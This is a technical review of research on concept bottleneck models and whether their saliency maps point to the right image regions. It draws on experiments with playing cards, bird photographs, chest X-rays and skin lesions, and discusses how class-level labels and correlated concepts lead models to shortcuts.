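Most published scores compare a concept's map with the annotated region instead. These scores show whether the map for "red wing" falls on the wing, but they involve no standard network, so they can't show that a CBM does better than one. In *CBM-Bench*, for example, Alshami and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 on all three datasets but used it only as a baseline for label accuracy. On CUB it classified 73% of the birds correctly, and the six CBMs classified 70% to 74%. The benchmark doesn't include an EPG score for the ResNet-50's species output, measured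 against the same bird masks, which would have allowed a comparison of label maps on real photographs.

### Playing cards

In 2024, Furby and colleagues directly compared CBMs with a standard network. In earlier work on CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues had found that concept maps fell outside the named part, and in 2023 Furby and colleagues had found that the maps covered the whole bird. They began the 2024 study suspecting that CUB's inaccurate labels, rather than the design of CBMs, caused this poor localisation.

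To test this, they generated images in which every concept label is correct. Each image shows three playing cards in a line on a random background, and the size, angle and position of the cards vary. The concepts are individual cards, such as "four of clubs". The label is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker, which has six ranks, from "high card" to "straight flush". There are three variants of the dataset, each with 10,000 images, of which 7,000 are for training:

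- **Random cards.** The three cards come at random from a full pack of 52, so no cards occur together more often than chance. The ranks are very uneven, with 5,191 training images of "high card" and only 20 of "straight flush".
- **Poker cards.** All six ranks are about equally common, so some cards occur together more often than others. Only 48 different straight flushes exist, and copies of them fill 1,166 training images.
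- **Class-level poker cards.** Each rank always has the same three cards, so the whole dataset contains six hands and 11 different cards.

The first two variants have instance-level labels and the third has class-level labels. In all three, every card labelled as present is visible in the image.

The concept predictor was a VGG-11, a fairly small convolutional network, and the label predictor had two linear layers. The standard network had the same architecture and trained on the poker cards without the concept loss. Furby and colleagues trained each model five times. The CBMs got more than 99.9% of the concept labels right. Always answering "absent" would score 94.2% on the 52-card variants, because 49 of the 52 cards are missing from every image, but the CBMs' accuracy is high enough above that to show that they recognised the cards.

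Furby and colleagues then computed LRP maps for each concept and measured how much of the relevance on the three cards fell on the card matching the concept.

| Network | Positive relevance on the named card | Negative relevance on the named card |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, random cards | mostly 70–80% | mostly 10–30% |
| CBM, poker cards | mostly 70–80% | mostly 10–30% |
| Standard network, poker cards | about 30–40% | about 30–40% |
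| Even spread over three cards | 33% | 33% |

The CBM results are good evidence that concept labels alone can lead a network to use the right part of an image. The training data contained no information about where each card was, yet the named card received more than twice its even share of the positive relevance, and most of the negative relevance fell on the other two cards. The maps for the poker cards were as well localised as those for the random cards, so moderate correlation between concepts did not visibly worsen localisation.

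Playing cards are an easy case, though, because they are separate objects with their own printed symbols, whereas a bird's wing adjoins its back and breast and varies with the bird's pose. The measure also leaves out relevance on the background, so these percentages aren't comparable with EPG scores.

### Why the standard network scored about a third

Saliency spread evenly over three cards would score 33%, and the design of the comparison made a score near that almost inevitable for the standard network. Its score of 30–40% is therefore weak evidence that it localises much worse than a CBM.

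The order of the units in a standard network is arbitrary. If two units swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same label. Training therefore does nothing to make the unit in the "four of clubs" position respond to that card rather than to any other. The units' outputs, read as concept predictions, were right 50.25% of the time, which is about chance and far below the 94.2% for always answering "absent".

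For any unit and any image, the shares of relevance on the three cards add up to 1. If a unit's name is unrelated to what it responds to, its share on the named card will average one third, however sharp or diffuse its maps are. Even a standard network with one unit for each card would score about 33%, because almost all of its units would have the wrong names.

The example maps in the paper show the standard network's relevance spread over all three cards. This may suit the task. All three cards determine the rank of a hand, so a unit that combines them could be more useful than one that responds to a single card. Comparing label maps on this dataset wouldn't show which network localises better, because a correct label map should cover all three cards in both kinds of network.

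The standard network also hadn't learned the task well. It classified 67% of the poker hands correctly, compared with 96% for the joint CBM and 99% for the independent and sequential ones. Some of the difference in their saliency maps could therefore come from this gap in accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on CUB, by contrast, the standard network was more accurate than any CBM.

### Fairer baselines for concept outputs

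A better baseline would require first finding where, if anywhere, the standard network represents each concept. This is usually done with a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a concept from the activations of an already trained network. The output of a probe for "red wing" stands for that concept, so a saliency method can map it back to the pixels just as it does for a CBM.

Koh and colleagues trained such probes on their standard networks. On CUB, the probes got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3.1% for the joint CBM and 3.4% for the other two CBMs. The probes' average F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely reported concepts, was 0.77, while the CBMs scored 0.92. On the knee X-rays, the correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the CBMs. The standard networks therefore contained a good deal of information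 about the concepts, but less than the CBMs. Koh and colleagues compared the accuracy of the probes and CBMs but not their saliency maps. Comparing the maps would show whether concept supervision changes the evidence used to predict a concept or only makes the prediction more accurate.

Another approach is to weaken the concept loss, since a joint CBM becomes a standard network as the weight of that loss goes to zero. Alshami and colleagues trained their six CBMs with weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They measured semantic coherence, which is whether a concept's map marks similar-looking things in different images. Coherence hardly changed as the weight fell, though it might be expected to fall too if concept supervision made the maps sharper. The main exception was on CUB, where the three models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor had their best coherence at larger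 weights.

This is only weak evidence against a sharpening effect, because a coherent map can highlight the wrong place, and even a weight of 0.001 may be enough to determine what each unit represents. The tests at different weights don't include EPG, which would have been more informative.

They do include SUB, the benchmark of synthetic birds with one attribute replaced. A larger weight generally helped the models recognise the new attribute, but it made them worse at detecting that the old one was gone. If larger weights had made the concept scores follow the visible part more closely, both results should have improved. The models may instead have marked more attributes as present overall.

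### Cards that always appear together

The saliency maps were much worse for the class-level poker cards, even though the CBMs predicted 99.99% of the concept labels correctly. For most concepts, only a small share of the positive relevance fell on the concept's own card. The six hands in this dataset partly explain the failure.

| Rank | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ |
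| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ |

The two and four of hearts always appear together, so their concepts always have the same label. A network can use either card to predict both concepts without making mistakes in training, so the labels don't favour matching each concept to its own card. The same is true of the six and nine of diamonds. Furby and colleagues count the three of hearts as inseparable from the two and the four, but their list of hands also includes it in the straight.

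The four of clubs and the four of spades were the clear exceptions, with most of their positive relevance on the correct card. Each appears in two hands that share no other cards. The paper concludes that a concept must appear with different combinations of other concepts for a CBM to find the right features.

Appearing with different cards wasn't always enough, however, for a card's map to fall in the right place. The four of diamonds also appears in two hands with entirely different companions, but the paper doesn't list it among the exceptions. The five of diamonds appears in three hands, more than any other card, yet in the "pair" hand its map fell on the five of clubs, as did the map for the ten of hearts. The five of clubs had a high share of relevance on its own card, but this is misleading because the network was using that card for all three concepts.

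With only six possible hands, a network can infer every concept once it has identified the hand. The five of clubs appears only in the pair, so a network that detects it can infer that the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts are there too. Class-level labels make the same kind of inference possible for birds. Saralajew and colleagues found that their bird model relied heavily on the bird's head when trained with class-level labels, but much less when trained with instance-level ones.

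Comparing the class-level cards with the other two variants is more informative than the comparison with the standard network. All the CBMs had the same architecture, a concept loss and nearly perfect concept accuracy, but only those that saw the cards in many combinations had well-localised maps. The class-level dataset also has far fewer concepts and hands, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of class-level labels from that of having so few combinations. Furby and colleagues say that class-level labels make good localisation harder but not impossible.

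### Does a concept score contain information about other concepts?

Furby and colleagues also used the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) to measure whether each concept score carries more information about other concepts than it should. The OIS compares two tables. Entry Oᵢⱼ of the "oracle" table records how well a small helper network predicts concept j from the true value of concept i. Entry Pᵢⱼ of the "purity" table records how well such a network predicts concept j from the model's score for concept i.

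The entries are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) · √( Σᵢⱼ (Pᵢⱼ − Oᵢⱼ)² ).

The OIS is twice the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two tables. An OIS of 0 means the model's scores predict the other concepts exactly as well as the true labels do. An OIS near 1 means every score predicts every concept, even though the true labels are unrelated.

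The models trained on poker cards had an average OIS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for those trained on random cards and 0.26 for the class-level models. The standard deviation was 0.03 for random cards and 0.02 for the other two.

An OIS of 0.2 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1 in AUC. The class-level models have the most impure concepts, but they differ from the other models much less in impurity than in their saliency maps. The difference between random and poker cards is within one standard deviation and may be noise.

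Training on random cards might also give a model a slightly higher OIS without making it worse, because OIS squares the differences and so counts missing information the same as extra information. Furby and colleagues tested both models on poker cards, where some cards help to predict others. A model trained on random cards never learned those links, so its scores contain less information about other cards than the true labels do, which raises its OIS.

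A well-localised concept can still be impure. In the class-level models, the score for the four of clubs, one of the two well-localised concepts, also predicted the six and nine of diamonds. The four of clubs never appears in the same hand as those cards, so the extra information must come from images without it. In those images, its score always rounds to "absent" but can vary slightly with the hand. The relevance shares come from images that contain the named card, so they can't show this variation.

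Conversely, OIS can miss a concept that depends on the wrong card. The two and four of hearts always appear together, so if a network used the four to predict the two, its prediction would still contain the right information. The OIS could then be 0 even though the map was on the wrong card. Furby and colleagues didn't report an OIS for the standard network, so this part of the study doesn't compare the two kinds of model either.

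### Chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues repeated their analysis on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays. They used 13 observations as concepts, including "fracture", "edema" and "support devices" (such as a pacemaker), and used "no findings" as the label. An automatic system had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. Furby and colleagues counted observations it had marked as uncertain as present, so some of the labels are wrong. Their model was a DenseNet-121, a much deeper convolutional network than the VGG-11, and it had already been trained on ordinary photographs.

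The CBMs predicted about 75% of the concept labels correctly. Furby and colleagues checked the maps against outlines that two radiologists had drawn for an earlier study. The example maps for "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) fell mostly inside the outlines, but the one for "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) marked only part of the heart, and the one for "support devices" missed the device. Averaged over images and training runs, even the best-localised concept had just under 40% of its positive relevance inside the outline.

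That figure is hard to interpret without the sizes of the outlines, since a map with no information would score well on a concept that fills much of the lungs. The almost equal shares of positive and negative relevance inside the outlines are more worrying. On the playing cards, the gap between these shares was a large part of the evidence that the CBMs used the right card.

Poor concept predictions probably explain some of the low scores. Several concepts had an AUC below 0.5 on the test images, which is worse than guessing, and a saliency map can hardly show the right evidence for a concept the network can't recognise. The scores are therefore not clear evidence that CBMs localise badly on X-rays when they do learn the concepts.

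Furby and colleagues also made class-level versions of CheXpert by keeping only X-rays with the most common combination of three, four or five observations. The concepts marked as present then always occurred together, and their saliency maps became nearly identical. With the original dataset, the maps differed clearly between concepts. Many of these maps come from Guided Grad-CAM, a method that sanity checks have cast doubt on. However, it produced different maps for different concepts in the original models, so it can't fully explain the similarity.

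The relevance shares were less clear-cut. The original models scored higher for some concepts, such as "consolidation", and the class-level models for others, such as "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues suggest that a single map shared by all concepts will score well for whichever concept it happens to match. They compared models trained with two kinds of concept label but trained no standard network on the X-rays, so their results don't show whether a CBM localises better than a standard network.

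### Birds on the wrong background

Koh and colleagues ran a background-swap experiment that gives evidence about label predictions without using saliency maps. In their dataset, TravelingBirds, the background for each species changes between training and testing. For example, black-billed cuckoos appear on forest paths in the training images and in coffee shops in the test images.

| Model | Species error, ordinary CUB | Species error, swapped backgrounds | Concept error, ordinary CUB | Concept error, swapped backgrounds |
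|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate model on ordinary photographs, but when the backgrounds were swapped it was 13 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the other models. This gap is much larger than the variation between training runs, and it is the best evidence that a CBM's label depends less on the background than a standard network's does.

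The design of a CBM does not guarantee this result. In training, each species had its own type of scene, and the species determines all 112 concept labels, so a CBM could have predicted every concept from the background alone. But to predict "red wing" from the background, it would have to learn several unrelated scenes, one for each red-winged species, whereas a standard network needs to learn only one scene to predict a species.

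The CBMs didn't ignore the background either. They still misidentified about half of the birds, and their concept error rose from about four wrong concepts per image to about eight. Some of the increase could have other causes, since a bird pasted onto any new scene may be harder to recognise.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the bottleneck itself helped. Koh and colleagues trained a network with a concept loss but no bottleneck on ordinary CUB, and its species error of 16.2% was the lowest of all the models. However, they don't report how it did with swapped backgrounds. If it had done as well there as the CBMs, the improvement would come from the concept labels, and the bottleneck would be unnecessary for this purpose.

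Later work supports Koh and colleagues' warning that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tested several newer designs on TravelingBirds. Ordinary CBMs were more robust to the changed backgrounds than MixCEM, a more flexible design related to concept embedding models, but lost this advantage when the dataset's concept set was incomplete. The paper hypothesises that the constant, or "global", concept representations in ordinary CBMs keep them from exploiting the background, whereas less constrained designs, such as concept embedding models, may exploit it.

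A concept set can also include the background, so a CBM can localise every concept well and still produce a label map that extends beyond the object. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test on images of land birds and water birds, in which water birds usually appear against water. A CBM with a linear label predictor used background concepts to separate the two. When the researchers retrained it with only bird-related concepts, its performance on the worst groups of images rose by about 0.13. Even if the original model's map for an "aquatic background" concept marked the water perfectly, its label map would include the water too.

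Error rates on TravelingBirds are only indirect evidence about saliency maps, and they can't show which part of the bird a model uses. Comparing the saliency maps for the species outputs directly would need little new data, because CUB already includes bird outlines. *AIM* (2025), a study of networks that learn to mask parts of their input, used these outlines to compute EPG on TravelingBirds. Doing the same for a CBM and a standard network would show whether the CBM's lower error comes with more attribution on the bird.

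### A comparison on real images

Such a comparison exists for skin lesions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to tell melanomas from moles in close-up photographs of the skin. The model first predicts visual characteristics that dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". It then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two characteristics of melanoma. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues don't call the model a CBM, but it has the same two steps, with a fixed rule as the label predictor.

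The baseline was a standard ResNet-50, the same network that the concept model uses, trained only on the diagnosis. Averaged over the two diagnoses, the concept model was 81% accurate and the baseline 80%, so accuracy can't explain the difference in their maps, though it might for the playing cards.

| Measure, from Grad-CAM maps | Concept model | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution inside the lesion, relative to outside | 35.9 | 4.1 |
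| Overlap with regions that clinicians marked (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the concept model's advantage looks larger on the ratio than on the overlap. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the attribution outside the lesion can be close to zero, which makes the ratio very large. It was above 300 for 19 of the 196 test images with the concept model and for 4 with the baseline. The overlap doesn't have this problem, and the concept model's advantage on it is modest. Chanda and colleagues got similar results for the overlap with six of the eight network architectures they tried.

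These results can't be credited to the concepts, because the model also learned from region labels. Fourteen dermatologists had marked where each characteristic appeared in the training images. Chanda and colleagues added a loss that penalised the model when its Grad-CAM maps didn't match those regions, and they gave it ten times the weight of the loss on the characteristics. They then used Grad-CAM to compare the model with the baseline. Unlike the baseline, the concept model had therefore been trained on something very close to the test.

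The comparison also sets saliency maps for concepts against saliency maps for labels. The concept model's diagnosis rule counts characteristics and has no useful gradient, so the model's maps presumably come from the characteristics, while the baseline's come from the diagnosis.

Training a third network on the characteristics without the region loss would have separated the two effects. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* reports a similar test for its own CBM, which also learns from region labels. The same architecture had a much lower Concept Trustworthiness Score without the region objectives. Region labels can therefore greatly improve localisation in a model that already has concept labels, and they may account for most or all of the advantage in the melanoma study.

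## Why do models trained on bird photographs look at the wrong part of the bird?

CBMs trained on CUB seem to infer many concepts from the species, so a saliency map for the wing or the leg highlights whatever identifies the species, often the head. The main cause is class-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same concepts. A network can therefore predict the concepts by recognising the species, without examining each part. Labels for individual photographs reduce the problem but don't remove it.

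### Maps that cover the whole bird

Margeloiu and colleagues reported the problem in 2021. They trained joint and independent CBMs on the class-level labels and used saliency maps to trace the concept scores back to the pixels. CUB splits "wing pattern" into yes-or-no concepts such as "solid", "spotted" and "striped". With Integrated Gradients, the maps for these concepts covered the whole bird in both models. For "leg colour", they tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. None of the three methods marked the leg in either model.

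The saliency maps came from training images on which both models predicted the concept correctly, so wrong predictions can't explain them. But the evidence is a few example images with no localisation score, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit CBMs.

In 2023, Furby and colleagues repeated the test with LRP and a VGG-16 network. They trained four CBMs (one independent, one sequential and two joint), which predicted 95% to 97% of the class-level labels correctly. The relevance again spread over most of the bird, and was often most strongly positive or negative at the eye. In the independent model, the peaks averaged about 100 pixels from the named part in images 299 pixels wide, not much closer than random peaks would be.

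The saliency maps for different concepts were also very similar. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were nearly identical in the independent and sequential models. Sometimes the map for an absent concept looked like the map for a present one with the signs reversed. A few maps seemed right, such as one for the dagger-shaped bill of an elegant tern, but the same model used the same features for other concepts on that photograph. Someone who saw only the bill map would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to find bills. The models also correctly predicted that a Le Conte's sparrow has a bill shorter than its head, even though the bill isn't visible in the photograph.

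### Predicting concepts from the species

A model that first recognises the species and then looks up its concepts would produce maps like these. Suppose a photograph could show species A or species B, and the model gives A a probability of p and B a probability of 1 − p. Let aⱼ be 1 if species A has concept j and 0 if it doesn't, and let bⱼ be the same for species B. The model's score for concept j is then

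cⱼ = aⱼ · p + bⱼ · (1 − p),

and its gradient map is

∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ = (aⱼ − bⱼ) · ∂p/∂xᵢ.

Every concept that species A has and species B lacks gets the same saliency map, which marks the pixels that separate the two species. Concepts that only B has get that map with the signs reversed. Concepts that both species share get a blank map, because their scores don't depend on which species is in the photograph. If the head separates A from B, the map for "white belly" will mark the head.

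Real networks don't contain an explicit table of species, and with 200 species the maps would vary more than in this example. LRP maps aren't gradients either. Still, the example reproduces the near-identical maps and the reversed signs that Furby and colleagues found.

Concept accuracy can't detect this shortcut on CUB. The concept labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a model that identified each species correctly and looked up its concepts would score 100%. In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues warned more generally that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation data are skewed.

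Images of birds with altered features can reveal this problem. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark of synthetic birds, gives the example of a blue jay with a yellow crown. A CBM trained on CUB still predicted a blue crown, and it predicted exactly the same full list of concepts as for an ordinary blue jay.

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where the accuracy of CBMs on CUB comes from. They first trained three kinds of classifier to identify the species using only the concepts that crowdworkers had marked on each photograph. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, where guessing would score 0.5%. Their joint CBM and their CEM, both trained on class-level labels, identified 73% and 77%.

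A CBM that uses only the right parts could score above 37.5%. The marks are noisy, and a yes-or-no mark for "red wing" leaves out the shade of red, which a network could use legitimately. Keeping only the marks that the crowdworkers were sure of removed too much information, and accuracy fell to about 25%. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a rough reference band. The gap of 35 to 40 percentage points is a good reason to look for other sources of information, but it doesn't show that the models use the wrong part.

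### Why class-level labels favour the head

A class-level label still describes a part when it is out of view, so the head can be a better guide to the label than the part itself. Suppose a species has a striped tail, and in 100 photographs of it the tail is out of sight in 30 and the head in 5. All 100 have the class-level label "striped tail". A predictor that uses only the tail has to guess on 30 photographs, while one that recognises the species by its head has to guess on only 5, so training favours the head. Accurate instance-level labels would instead be "absent" for the 30 photographs without a visible tail. A predictor using the tail could then be right every time, while one using the head would be wrong on about 30.

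Such mismatches are common in CUB. Bader and colleagues examined 17 attributes and found that when the class-level label marks an attribute as present, the crowdworker's mark for the individual photograph agrees only 57.5% of the time. Crowdworkers make mistakes, so the attribute was probably visible in some of the photographs where the two disagree. But a network has to predict "present" for all of them to match the class-level labels.

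Class-level and instance-level labels disagree on about 18% of image–concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of these, according to Saralajew and colleagues, the crowdworker saw the concept but the class-level label marks it as absent. This happens when only some birds of a species, such as the males, have a feature. A predictor that correctly found the feature on those birds would be penalised, while one that identified the species and looked up its label would not.

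### Following a concept score back to one patch

The maps of Margeloiu, Furby and their colleagues depend on attribution methods. The small-patch CBM of Saralajew and colleagues doesn't need one. Its underlying network, BagNet-33, describes each patch of 33 by 33 pixels separately. For concept i, the model turns the patch at position (u, v) into a vector zᵢ(u, v), compares it with a vector pᵢ that it has learned for the concept, and keeps the best match:

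sᵢ = max over (u, v) of cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ).

The score is the cosine similarity for a single patch, which covers about 2% of the 224-pixel image. Other pixels can change the score only if they produce a better match elsewhere. The position of the best match therefore shows which patch the score comes from.

This small-patch model was trained twice, once with class-level labels and once with instance-level labels. The labels recorded only whether a concept was present, and neither version learned from the positions of the body parts. The table gives the share of best-matching patches that were close enough to the named part to count as correct.

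| Part that the concept names | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The paper describes the cut-off in terms of the box around the bird, but its formula uses the image width, which gives about 34 pixels. With that cut-off, a randomly placed peak would count as correct about 7% of the time, or less for a part near the edge of the image.

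With class-level labels, the model used the head as a proxy for concepts on the body, wings and tail. Its score of 0.80 for head concepts is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to distinguish parts, because a model that used the head for every concept would also score well on head concepts. With instance-level labels, it scored lower on the head but much higher on the body and wings. The ratio of the head score to the body score fell from 4.4 to 1.3.

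These results are the best evidence that the labels cause much of the problem, because both versions had the same architecture and trained on the same photographs and concepts. Apart from the labels, the only difference was that the instance-level version gave less weight to marks the crowdworker was unsure of.

A harder test uses pairs of concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a white belly and a white throat, and measures how often the best patch for one concept is closer to its own part than to the other part. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, so even the better version often failed to tell the two parts apart.

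Tails and legs had very low scores with both kinds of label. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to their small size, their position at the edge of the bird and the eight-pixel spacing of the patches. The instance-level labels may also contribute. Some crowdworkers marked body and tail concepts on photographs that show only the head, which rewards the model for guessing those concepts from the head. Labels marking a part as not observable also had only a tenth of the weight of definite ones, so training did little to discourage the model from predicting tail concepts for birds whose tails were out of view.

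Better localisation didn't lead to higher concept accuracy. The small-patch model matched the instance-level labels 80% of the time when trained on class-level labels, and 75% when trained on instance-level labels. An ordinary CBM scored 81% after class-level training and 80% after instance-level training. A model that identified every species correctly and looked up its class-level labels would score about 82%, because the two kinds of label agree that often. Accuracy on instance-level labels alone therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the right part of the bird.

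### How much of the image a score can use

Saralajew and colleagues varied the size of the receptive field, the area of an image that can affect a unit, to see how much information about the species the concept scores would lose. They trained four models on class-level concept labels with no loss term for species prediction, then froze the concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

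| Underlying network | Patch behind each feature | Species accuracy from concept scores | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 72% | 95.8% | 0.93 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% | 0.83 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% | 0.80 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% | 0.74 |

ResNet-50's scores contain far more information about the species than the small-patch models' scores. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of this information comes from outside a local patch. With BagNet-33, species accuracy is close to the 37.5% achievable from the crowdworkers' marks.

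The smaller receptive fields also make the concept predictions worse. A patch nine pixels wide can show a colour but not the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing. In an example from Furby and colleagues, a CBM marked 24 of the 112 concepts as present for a Baltimore oriole. If that number is typical, a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than the 76.2% in the last row. The AUC of 0.74 shows that the BagNet-9 scores still contain some information about the concepts, but not much.

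The sweep measures how much the scores reveal about the species, not which part of the bird they depend on. A network that sees only small patches is worse at recognising most things, so some of the drop from 72% to 16% may reflect this general weakness rather than the loss of misleading evidence. The right amount of species information can also come from the wrong part of the bird. BagNet-33's 43% looks reasonable next to the reference figure, but the model used the head for belly and wing concepts.

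Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, reached a different conclusion about receptive fields. They used simple images in which each position holds a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so that one shape gives no information about another. They then searched for changes outside a shape's region that would most alter that shape's concept score. Seven-layer networks were the easiest to mislead, and their scores moved by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deeper networks were still easier to mislead when all the networks had the same receptive field.

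The two results are compatible because Raman and colleagues looked for the worst possible change to an image, which may never occur in a photograph, while the audit measured what the scores contain on ordinary photographs. Raman and colleagues also measured the receptive field at the end of the convolutional layers. If later layers combine the whole image, as they do in many networks, a concept score can depend on all of it even when that receptive field is small. In the small-patch model, no later layer mixes the patches.

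Huang and colleagues suspected another feature of the architecture, average pooling, where the network averages its features over all positions before it predicts the concepts. This mixes evidence from the wing with evidence from the head. Average pooling may contribute, but it can't be the only cause, because the small-patch model doesn't have it and still used the head.

The way a standard CBM computes its scores may also help to explain why its maps look alike. If h(x) is the vector of image features and wᵢ the weights for concept i, the score is

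sᵢ = wᵢ · h(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. The length ‖h(x)‖ is the same for every concept. Anything in the image that makes the feature vector longer, without changing its direction, raises all the positive scores and lowers all the negative ones. The maps for all concepts then share a component, with the opposite sign for absent concepts, even if the model never identifies the species.

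Saralajew and colleagues found that, in a standard CBM, this length had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of concepts whose scores were close to their limit. When they fixed the lengths of both vectors, species accuracy fell from 40% to 3%, but concept accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. The length therefore carried a lot of information about the species and very little about individual concepts. They didn't test whether fixing the lengths also made the concept maps less alike.

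### Blurring the named part

When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird named in a concept, CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, almost the same as when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

The predicted species can change when the concept scores don't, because CEM's label predictor uses the vector behind each concept as well as the score that a user sees. A linear classifier identified 70% of the species from the scores and 75% from the vectors, while CEM identified 77%. A user who checked the scores to find out why the prediction had changed would usually see almost no difference. The audit gives no comparable rate for blurring other areas, so some of the changes may be reactions to the blur itself.

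Raman and colleagues had earlier obtained almost the same result for CEM by blacking out parts instead of blurring them. The table shows the average change in the concept scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Model | Named part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

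In one example, the model still predicted a bird's tail colour after the tail was hidden. The COCO dataset consists of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, labelled separately for each image. The ordinary CBM distinguished the right object from the wrong one more clearly on COCO than it distinguished bird parts on CUB. This fits the explanation based on labels, but separate objects are also easier to tell apart than parts of one bird.

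CEM's scores are probabilities, and a probability near 1 can stay near 1 even when much of the evidence for it is missing. The difference between the two columns therefore matters more than the size of the changes.

The small-patch model's scores did respond to blurring, but mostly for concepts on the head. With class-level labels, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts and by 0.135 for concepts elsewhere on the bird. It changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases for head concepts and 13.9% for the others. This agrees with the positions of the best-matching patches, which the blurring test doesn't use.

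### Labels, architecture and training objective

Concept bottleneck models can use the wrong part of the bird even when the species loss doesn't affect the concept predictor. Margeloiu and colleagues found the problem in independent models too, and the small-patch model that used the head to predict belly concepts was trained only on concept labels.

Joint training adds species information to the concept scores. When Saralajew and colleagues added a species loss to the small-patch model, the accuracy of species predictions made from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while its concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Joint training doesn't always lower concept accuracy, since the joint CBM of Koh and colleagues made slightly fewer concept errors than their other CBMs. The audit tested localisation only in models trained without a species loss, so it doesn't show whether joint training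 also moves the peaks to a different part.

A large receptive field allows a network to use the wrong part but doesn't force it to. The playing-card CBMs of Furby and colleagues weren't restricted to small patches, yet they mostly used the right card when the cards appeared in varied combinations. The bird model that was restricted to small patches had class-level labels, and it used the head. The part a model uses therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the receptive field, although cards and birds differ in many other ways.

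The audit doesn't show how much of the failure each factor causes. Saralajew and colleagues caution that they didn't train a model for every combination of settings, and that replacing ResNet-50 with a BagNet may change more than the receptive field.

Instance-level labels aren't a complete remedy either. Bader and colleagues trained CBMs on both kinds of label and tested them on SUB.

| Model | Labels | Recognised the new attribute | Marked the old attribute as absent |
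|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Independent CBM | instance-level | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Joint CBM | class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Joint CBM | instance-level | 27.1% | 67.1% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% |

With instance-level labels, the CBMs were better at detecting that the old attribute was gone but worse at recognising the new one, possibly just because they marked fewer attributes as present. In either case, they were far less accurate than people, who found the altered attributes easy to see.

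Noise in CUB's instance-level labels probably explains some of this, but accurate labels would not fully solve the problem. The photographs show real species, in which a certain crown usually comes with a certain wing, bill and tail. No blue jay in the training images has a yellow crown, for example. A network can therefore predict the colour of the crown from the wing and make few mistakes in training.

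## Why do correlated concepts make input features hard to separate?

If red-winged birds in the training photographs usually have striped heads, a network can predict "red wing" from either the wing or the head with nearly the same training loss. Which part it uses then depends on factors such as how clearly each part shows and how quickly the network learns it. The most accurate predictor often uses both.

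### Concepts that always occur together

If "red wing" and "striped head" are either both present or both absent in every training photograph, a CBM can correctly predict "red wing" from the wing and "striped head" from the head. Swapping the two outputs, so that the wing determines "striped head" and the head determines "red wing", leaves every prediction on those photographs unchanged. The concept loss and the label loss are therefore unchanged too, so the training data give no reason to prefer the original model to the swapped one.

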